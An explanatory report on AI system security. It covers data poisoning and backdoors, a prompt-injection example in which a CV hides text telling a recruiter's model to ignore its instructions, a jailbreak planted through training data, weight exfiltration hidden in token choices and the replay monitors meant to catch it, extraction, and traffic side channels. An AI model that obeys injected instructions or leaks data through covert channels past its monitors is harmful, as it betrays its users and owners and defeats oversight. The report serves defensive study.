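# Confidentiality and integrity of networked AI systems, and how to check whether their outputs can be trusted

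## What can be stolen or altered in an AI system on a network

An AI system that answers questions or writes code is software running on networked computers. Its main part is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Ordinary programs store the weights, pass requests to the model and return its answers. An intruder can attack any of these parts.

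In computer security, confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and integrity means that only authorised people can change it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply both terms to AI. Confidentiality covers the model's weights, training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs, while integrity covers the weights, the training data and the machines that train and run the model. They argue that integrity has had too little attention. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

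The owner may not notice a theft or an alteration. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, and the system keeps working. An alteration changes what users receive, but most users have nothing to compare it with.

### One request through the chain

Suppose a recruiter's program asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and pastes the CV below the instruction. The score depends on every link in this chain:

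| Link | What an intruder there can read | What an intruder there can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private or licensed documents | Documents and labels from which the model learns |
| Training run | Code, methods, unfinished copies of the weights | Code, settings and the resulting weights |
| Weights file | The weights, and so a working copy of the model | Any of the numbers, or program code packed with them |
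| Model hub | Unreleased models, account keys | The file behind a familiar name |
| Server | Weights, prompts and answers in memory | Which model runs, and which tokens it returns |
| System prompt and settings | The operator's standing instructions | Those instructions, the filters, the sampling settings |
| Router | Prompts and answers in transit | Where a request goes, and the text in both directions |
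| User | Past conversations, connected files | Documents the user passes on, the answer on the screen |

Developers gather much of their training text from public web pages, which strangers control. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how attackers may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Putting material into training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. It can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain input is present. In a real-world case in 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then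 get past the model's safety restrictions.

Developers download finished models from sites called model hubs. Some model file formats carry program code along with the weights, and loading the file runs that code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that in February 2024 researchers found roughly a hundred models with malicious code that would run this way on Hugging Face, the main hub. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to 21,000 references in more than 5,000 code repositories, and found that developers frequently loaded the models without checking the file or its origin.

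A server has to send tokens to its clients, so a compromised server can breach confidentiality by hiding stolen data in its choice of tokens. The owner can monitor and slow this leak, as Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, but no engineering can stop it. An intruder can also breach integrity by changing the server or its settings, which can alter the model's answers without changing the weights file. For example, a single routing rule can send the recruiter's requests to a different version of the model.

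AI systems depend on a large amount of third-party software. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that, with all their dependencies, they came to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Agents, which are models that use tools and keep a memory between sessions, can be attacked in more places. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers and argues, with a formal proof, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Similarly, in the recruiter's chain, a perfect check of the weights file would not show that a router had rewritten the score.

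### NIST's names for the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as weights, training data or the documents a model consults. In misuse enablement, a goal specific to models that generate content, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system.

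They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls. Training data control and model control come early in the chain. Resource control means control over documents or web pages the model reads while it works. Query access means only the ability to send requests, which any paying customer has.

NIST's terms differ from older security usage in ways that can mislead. NIST uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in this field use "privacy" for both secrets about the model and exposure of the people in its training data. The taxonomy also leaves out ordinary break-ins, so it covers reconstructing part of a model by querying it but not copying the weights off a poorly protected server. NIST's "integrity violation" is broader than unauthorised change to a file, since an attacker can use a hostile document to misdirect a model without altering any of its files.

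### Hashes, signatures and the unreadable file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A recipient who has the correct hash can therefore detect any alteration. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file.

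With ordinary software, outsiders can also read the source code and, where the build process is reproducible, compile it again and compare hashes. If the hashes match, nobody tampered with the build. Neither check works for a trained model. Its weights are billions of numbers, and a person cannot infer from them how the model will behave. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that repeating the same training procedure produces different weights, because small differences in scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. An attacker who poisons a training run at a legitimate developer therefore obtains a harmful model with a valid hash and signature.

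Developers can attach a provenance record to a file, which is a signed statement of the data, code and process used to produce the file. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose refusing or quarantining models that lack this record. They add that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

### Data that acts as instructions

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that a model obeys as if its user had written it. It is possible because a language model, unlike a well-built database program, does not keep commands apart from the data they act on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who adds hidden text to a CV. The text tells the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions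 and approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply.

Older injection attacks can be reliably prevented. In SQL, the language programs use to query databases, a developer can mark a value so that the database never executes it. A language model, however, receives the instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give priority to its operator's instructions or by marking the CV as untrusted. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop the attack completely, and advises designers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

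### Same input, different output

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a second program, the sampler, then draws one token, with higher scores more likely to win. The random numbers for the draw come from a starting number, the sampling seed. In the method that most current systems use, the sampler adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

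token = the *i* for which ℓ*ᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ* is largest

Here ℓ*ᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the random number generated from the seed for that token, and *T*, the temperature, sets how much the random numbers affect the choice. Suppose the model scores "suitable" at 3.0 and "unsuitable" at 2.5, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the model writes "unsuitable". Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same scores and seed gets the same word.

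However, the scores can vary slightly even when the input is the same. Computers round their sums, so the result depends on the order of addition. A machine that keeps about sixteen digits computes (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0 but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. On a busy server, the order changes with the number of other requests in progress. The error is tiny and matters only where two tokens almost tie, but one different token changes the text on which all later tokens depend. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the sampler always took the top-scoring token.

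Even with the seed fixed, an honest server's output can differ from a replay, which means running the same input through a trusted copy of the model. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues compared the two across four models, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed, and 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one difference. Rounding, not tampering, caused these benign mismatches.

### What "trusted" can mean

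A verifier can test whether an output matches what a named reference model would have produced from a named input, but not whether the output should be believed. Karvonen and colleagues make this test exact with a specification that fixes the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed. The verifier then checks whether rounding could explain any differences from the reference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard that needs no seed and requires that, for every input, the provider's answers follow the same probabilities as those of the advertised model. This standard is easier to apply from outside, but it lets a dishonest provider choose among many plausible answers, while a fixed seed leaves almost no choice.

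An output can fail the test with no attacker involved. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at the AI company Anthropic that kept a model from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, while the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

An output can also match a reference model's output and still be false. On one benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A check against the original version could have exposed the change, but the 16% of answers that the original got wrong would also have passed. NIST separates plain inaccuracy from attacks for a similar reason. The CV with the hidden command passes too, because the reference model would follow the same command if given the same CV. A reference model with a backdoor would likewise repeat the planted behaviour.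 A match is therefore only as reliable as the reference model and the input, which someone has to check separately.

### How many clean checks are enough

Replaying every output is expensive, so verifiers check a sample. Suppose an attacker alters a fraction *f* of all outputs, choosing them at random. One randomly chosen output is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence the verifier wants this to be at most 0.05, which gives

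*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

For *f* = 1%, *n* is 299 checks, and for *f* = 0.1% it is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, *n* is about 3 divided by *f*. If the attacker had altered at least 1% of outputs, all 299 checks would come back clean less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that a system with 299 clean checks is 95% likely to be free of tampering.

People have long applied the same reasoning to files in remote storage. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate that if a server has damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, an owner who checks 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of finding damage.

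The formula assumes that checking an altered output always detects the alteration. If a check detects only half of altered outputs, the verifier needs 598 checks at *f* = 1%. A clean result also cannot require a response to match its replay exactly, because at the mismatch rates that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured, between 123 and 261 of 299 honest responses would differ somewhere from their replay.

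Random alteration is a realistic assumption about a provider who cheats to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider who has a small, fixed probability of answering each request with a cheaper model. The assumption is a poor one when someone targets particular requests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who sends prompts that match well-known test questions to the genuine model and all others to a substitute. None of the answers to the test questions are altered, so checking more of them would not reveal the substitution.

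If a verifier draws its sample from real traffic after the answers have gone out, an attacker can't answer honestly only when it is being checked. Detection may still take too many checks to be practical. If an attacker alters only the answers to one customer, who sends one request in 100,000, a verifier sampling all traffic needs about 300,000 checks to be likely to find an altered answer. The customer needs to check only one of its own answers, since all of them are altered. But if the attacker alters only the answers to that customer's prompts that contain a particular phrase, the customer's sample will also miss the attack unless it includes one of those prompts.

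## Protecting the weights: which thefts can be stopped and which only slowed

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run another person's program on private data and be sure that the program would not leak it. Lampson's paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes the ways the data could get out. The program could save the data in a file for its author to collect, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also use what Lampson called covert channels, which are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as locking and unlocking a shared file in a pattern that an accomplice watches. Closing all of these channels is possible in principle but takes a lot of resources. For anyone who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much data the channels can carry, which takes fewer resources.

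The owner of a valuable AI model faces the same choice, because a model that sends nothing out is of no use to anyone.

### Why theft remains possible

The argument that nobody can fully prevent the theft of weights has four premises: a useful model must send output, people and suppliers need access, the software has undiscovered flaws, and copying the weights leaves the original in place.

Any useful system must produce output, so its owner can slow a leak of the weights through the server's answers but cannot stop it.

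Access by people and suppliers is easier to reduce. Engineers have to train, serve and repair the model, and other companies make the chips and run the data centres, but most of them never need to read the weights. Access given for work can still be misused. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Being able to use a model is much less serious than having its weights, but someone trying to steal the weights could start from the same kind of access.

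All large software has unknown flaws. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month of 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI now helps defenders as well as attackers find flaws, but nobody can show that none remain in the hundreds of millions of lines of code an AI system depends on. An owner can do better by letting only a small amount of code access the weights and checking that code exhaustively.

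Model weights, like any digital file, can be copied while the original stays in place, and the owner cannot undo the theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites leading models from Meta and the French company Mistral whose weights leaked permanently, though it treats one of the two cases as debatable. Encryption helps because a stolen copy is worthless without the key, but the processor still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

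An owner cannot bring the chance of theft to zero while the model is in use, though any particular thief may fail. The owner therefore has to ask what resources a theft would require and how long it would take.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Most are familiar, such as guessing passwords, tricking employees and exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the server run an attacker's code. The list also includes bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class:

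| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Access control, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, encryption during use, four independent layers |
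| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The top class of attacker is far more capable than most companies plan for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

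Adding layers of defence helps because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each of eight layers failed half the time, and they failed independently, an attacker would get through all eight about 0.4% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, an attacker needs to bribe only that person. RAND makes a similar point about the 38 methods, which is that heavy spending against hackers doesn't prevent theft through an unguarded door or from a forgotten backup.

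The levels rest on expert judgement, which is less reliable for the higher levels. RAND found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Past cases cannot resolve this disagreement, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public.

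Estimates of where companies stand are also informal. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would leave them vulnerable to theft by states.

### What an attack costs in late 2026

RAND ranked attackers by staff, skill and money. Attackers can now get some of that skill from AI models for very little money. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for the models to find. The institute built it with a security firm over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

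GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network.

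The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The dollar figures cover only the use of the model. The target was an ordinary company network, with far weaker protections than RAND recommends for weights. Results on real products are also more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

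The result undermines the assumption that a skilled, patient attack on a well-maintained network needs an expensive team, though it does not show how much stealing a frontier model's weights would cost. A criminal group with a capable model that has no safeguards could attempt operations that RAND's scheme assigns to a higher class of attacker, so a company that built its defences for SL3 in 2024 may now have less protection than the label suggests.

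### How long a theft takes

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to move them out. The time this takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the channel. Leading models take up terabytes, and one terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Over an open network link of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second, the copy takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. No security team can be expected to notice, understand and stop a theft in that time.

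Now suppose the owner blocks every route except the model's answers. The intruder has to hide the weights in the choice of words, and the owner checks a sample of the answers by replay. On one model, a Qwen system with 30 billion parameters, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that an attacker could hide about 0.03 bits in each token without setting off their alarm within 250 answers. If the service sends out 10¹² tokens a day, the intruder moves 3 × 10¹⁰ bits a day, and one terabyte takes

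8 × 10¹² bits ÷ (3 × 10¹⁰ bits per day) ≈ 267 days.

A key for encrypting files is often only 256 bits long. At the same 0.03 bits per token, leaking one takes about 8,500 tokens (256 ÷ 0.03), or a dozen answers of ordinary length.

| Channel | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Open link, 10¹⁰ bits per second | 13 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| Answers, 0.18 bits per token | 44 days | 1,400 tokens |
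| Answers, 0.03 bits per token | 267 days | 8,500 tokens |
| Answers, 0.01 bits per token | 800 days | 25,600 tokens |

The 0.18 in the table is the fastest rate at which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the sampling seed. Their alarm caught that attacker after a median of nine answers, so the 44-day theft would end on its first day. The 0.03 figure assumes an attacker who knows the seed, and it depends heavily on the model. With another Qwen model, the alarm caught the attacker in every trial at a slightly lower rate, 0.026 bits a token, after a median of 85 answers.

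The 267-day estimate also depends on other assumptions. It applies only if the intruder controls every server. With 1% of them, the theft would take about 73 years. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model can shorten the theft to about 67 days by first rounding the weights from 16 bits each to 4. The traffic of a trillion tokens a day is a round number for a very large service, and doubling it would halve the time.

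Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reached a similar result by a different calculation. For a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, their monitoring lengthened the theft from about one day to more than 200. They distinguish leaks that end before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks and give investigators a chance to step in, and leaks so slow that the model may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. By this standard, 267 days is a real obstacle, at least while developers replace their best models within a year.

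Rate limits protect large secrets but do almost nothing for small ones. If a secret can leak in a dozen answers, cutting the channel's capacity tenfold raises that to 120, which a busy server sends in moments.

This matters for more than keys, because some of a laboratory's most valuable knowledge takes up little space. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Thiergart notes that a secret of this kind may be a couple of lines of code. A full page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits. At the slow rate above, sending it takes about 800,000 tokens, which the service in the example produces in less than a tenth of a second.

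A thief may not need the network to steal the ideas behind the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for such insights to leak, and the people they consulted rated methods that work through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. Researchers discuss what they know in chat channels and at conferences, and take it to their next employer. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person and each system holds only part of the knowledge. This slows progress for researchers who cannot discuss their work. At the upper levels of protection, the measures also limit researchers' travel and communication. An owner could reasonably aim for a high level of protection for the weights and a lower one for the ideas.

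### The defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends keeping weights only on a limited number of monitored servers, and never on employees' own machines. In 2025, according to Thiergart, some laboratories still had weights on researchers' laptops. Removing stray copies mainly makes work less convenient. Limiting how many people can read the weights is more disruptive, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about it. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it can ease the dispute. But the number of copies can only fall so far, since a public service has to load the weights into the memory of every machine that answers requests.

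Two-person access means that no one can perform a sensitive operation alone. It stops a lone disgruntled employee or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login, but not two people working together or an intruder who has taken over both accounts. Thiergart and colleagues require two-person authorisation for critical operations on protected models, and two vetted people in any room that houses them. Every such task therefore takes more staff time, and the staff must be vetted. Thiergart and colleagues consider US government clearance too slow for the industry, which also employs many non-citizens in positions that are hard to fill. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

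With hardware-held keys, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chip. The chip keeps the key in a component that the rest of the computer cannot read, decrypts the weights for the calculation, and encrypts anything it sends back. An intruder who controls the server's operating system therefore sees only encrypted data. The server never holds the key, so the key cannot leak through the server's answers. This closes the worst gap in the arithmetic above, in which a thief sends out the key in a dozen answers and uses it to decrypt a backup stolen from somewhere less well guarded.

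Current chips fall short. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment (a protected area) in a separate processor, and that vendors do not claim their commercial designs withstand physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. New chip features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to negotiate with its suppliers now. Another drawback is that RAND's top level forbids any backup way to recover a lost key.

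Limits on outbound traffic increase the time needed to copy the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware device at the boundary of the area that holds the weights, with a fixed maximum rate that software cannot raise. The cap works even if every alarm fails. As they acknowledge, it depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need. To save capacity, the model's intermediate reasoning can stay inside the boundary, with only results sent out.

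This assumption fails for a public service. To make the theft of one terabyte take a year, the cap has to be about 254,000 bits a second. Plain text takes roughly 32 bits a token, so the cap allows about 690 million tokens a day. The service in the example sends nearly 1,500 times as many, and compressing the text would shrink that gap only a few-fold. This may explain the heated argument among RAND's experts, some of whom thought rate limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A research team reading summaries from an internal model can work within the cap, but a company with a hundred million customers has to combine a looser cap with monitoring of what the answers contain.

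The cap also affects developers who train one model across several sites, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft standard, any data above the cap has to travel on encrypted disks, which could make such training impossible or force developers to redesign it.

Full isolation is the most expensive defence. In the draft standard, the network for the most valuable models has no outside connection. The weights sit in separate enclosures inside that network, each within one building, and only code that the company has tested and signed can run there. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and incoming data is quarantined for screening. Such a network cannot serve the public directly, and is intended for a laboratory whose models do much of its own research and where outside customers matter less. RAND's 38 methods include ways into even isolated networks, and screening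 incoming data for hidden attacks is still an unsolved research problem.

### Whether the top level can be reached

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Optimists treat this as an engineering problem with a deadline. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about a hundred engineers and security specialists from laboratories, government and data-centre companies. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal. Thiergart concedes that the work started about three years late, but argues that even partial success makes attacks much more expensive.

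Sceptics doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use for two years against a major state's top-priority operation. They also doubt that companies would adopt the measures. In their experience, organisations that ask for this level of assurance balk at the isolation and supply-chain rules, use something weaker, and call it equivalent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. RAND defines SL5 modestly, as a system that one could plausibly claim would stop most top-priority operations. An 80% chance of keeping the weights from being stolen for two years is a more precise target, and a demanding one. If the risk is the same every month, the attacker's monthly chance of success has to stay below about 0.9% for all 24 months, even as the staff, software and hardware change.

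For a model that serves the public, the sceptics have the stronger case at present. RAND called for more research before such a model could meet SL5, Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a model at that level could answer requests at all, and the design in the 2026 draft has no outside connections. The optimists have the stronger case for an isolated internal model, because a hardware cap sets a known limit on how fast weights can leave over the network, even if the software has flaws. The attacker is then left with recruiting or coercing people, compromising the chip supply chain, or physically removing the weights. States are strongest in these areas, and nobody has yet tested the proposed defences there against a real opponent.

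### What the European Union asks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns several of these defences into commitments. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. From August 2026, the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

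Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. The explicit minimum is therefore close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Under the code, companies should also track every copy of unreleased weights, encrypt them, restrict and review who has access, and harden the software that can read them, for instance by limiting its output rate. They may use other measures that achieve the same goal. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing it would gain the thief little.

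The code does not require SL5. A company that expects states to attack has to plan for them, but the company itself judges whether to expect such attacks.

### Copying a model without breaking in

All the defences so far assume that the thief has to get inside the system. But a paying customer can also learn about a model from its answers. Extraction uses those answers to recover the actual weights, while distillation uses them to train a new model to imitate the original.

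Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated extraction on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each set of scores is 100,000 numbers long, but every set is a combination of the same 2,000 patterns. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 2,000 sets from different prompts can use standard linear algebra to count the patterns, which gives the length of the internal list, or the model's width. The attacker can also recover the final matrix from these patterns, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

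The interfaces returned scores for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore push each token to the top in turn and read its score. They recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack depended on an interface feature that providers could remove, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block or hinder it. It did not recover the deeper layers, which hold most of what a model has learned.

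Distillation is harder to block because it requires only the model's answers. The copier sends many prompts, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. The copier's model has different weights but behaves similarly on the kinds of task the prompts covered. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same month Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. Both accounts are based on the companies' own investigations, and neither establishes how much the copiers' models improved.

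Ordinary usage limits are weak against this kind of copying. The campaign against Claude used 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. RAND's SL3 includes a cap on requests from one login, but a copier can get around it by opening more accounts. A cap on total output doesn't help either. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the whole campaign would total 16 billion tokens, less than 2% of one day's traffic for a service that sends a trillion tokens a day. Providers can verify customers' identities, look for groups of accounts with similar prompts, and withhold the model's reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Each of these measures also inconveniences honest customers, and none can stop a customer from saving the answers it has paid for.

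## Protecting prompts, conversations and training data

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still expose users' data. Prompts travel over networks that others can watch and pass through server memory shared with other customers. Some of what users write may end up in a later model's training data. A document from a stranger can also make an agent send its user's files to someone else.

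### What encrypted traffic reveals

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but hardly changes its length. Anyone who can see the packets, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, can tell how much text each one carries and when it arrived. A leak like this, through something other than the content, is called a side channel.

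In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a model to guess the text of an answer from packet lengths alone. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the field, they reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The attack relied on servers sending one token per packet, so providers could weaken it by adding padding or sending several tokens together.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could recognise the topic of a conversation even when a provider groups its tokens. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the packets in each answer. They trained classifiers on this data to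 pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on unfamiliar wordings.

Each classifier's score was its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models and 71% on the most resistant one, Amazon's Nova Lite.

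A real eavesdropper would be looking for something much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case where one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The data cannot support a claim of no false alarms. Even if a test on all 11,716 background questions produced none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 11,716, by the rule of thumb for clean checks. In 10,000 conversations, that is about 2.6 false alarms, compared with a 20% chance of catching the one real target, so as few as 7% of the flags might be correct. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading the projections conservatively. However, an observer who watches the same person for weeks can combine many weak signals.

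They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked less well than on most:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding in each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

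In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models. The results were less consistent in real traffic. The classifiers still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 84% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix adds a string of random length to each streamed message, and Microsoft copied it. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft says the remaining risk on its Azure service is no longer practical. That is compatible with a score of 92.9%, because when the target is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the flagged conversations false alarms. In the main experiment, a model with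 a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of 2.3% when the observer tried to catch 10% of target conversations.

Applications built on these models may be less well protected. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of building such applications and found full defences in only one. Padding requires a change to the streaming format, which most application developers cannot make. In the *NetEcho* attack, the eavesdropper also uses the application as a customer, and collects a library of conversations with the traffic each one produced. A language model then writes a conversation that would fit the victim's traffic. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. The measure gives credit for similar meaning as well as exact words, and conversations in an application with a narrow purpose are easier to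 guess than those with a general chatbot.

In the largest follow-up of 2026, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models hosted on their own servers. From the encrypted traffic, they identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of prompt (one of six) 76.7% of the time. They also recorded teams of agents and identified the type of task (one of ten) with up to 90.7% accuracy. The study did not test the providers' fixes, but its results show how much unprotected streaming reveals and suggest that agent traffic is no harder to analyze than chatbot traffic.

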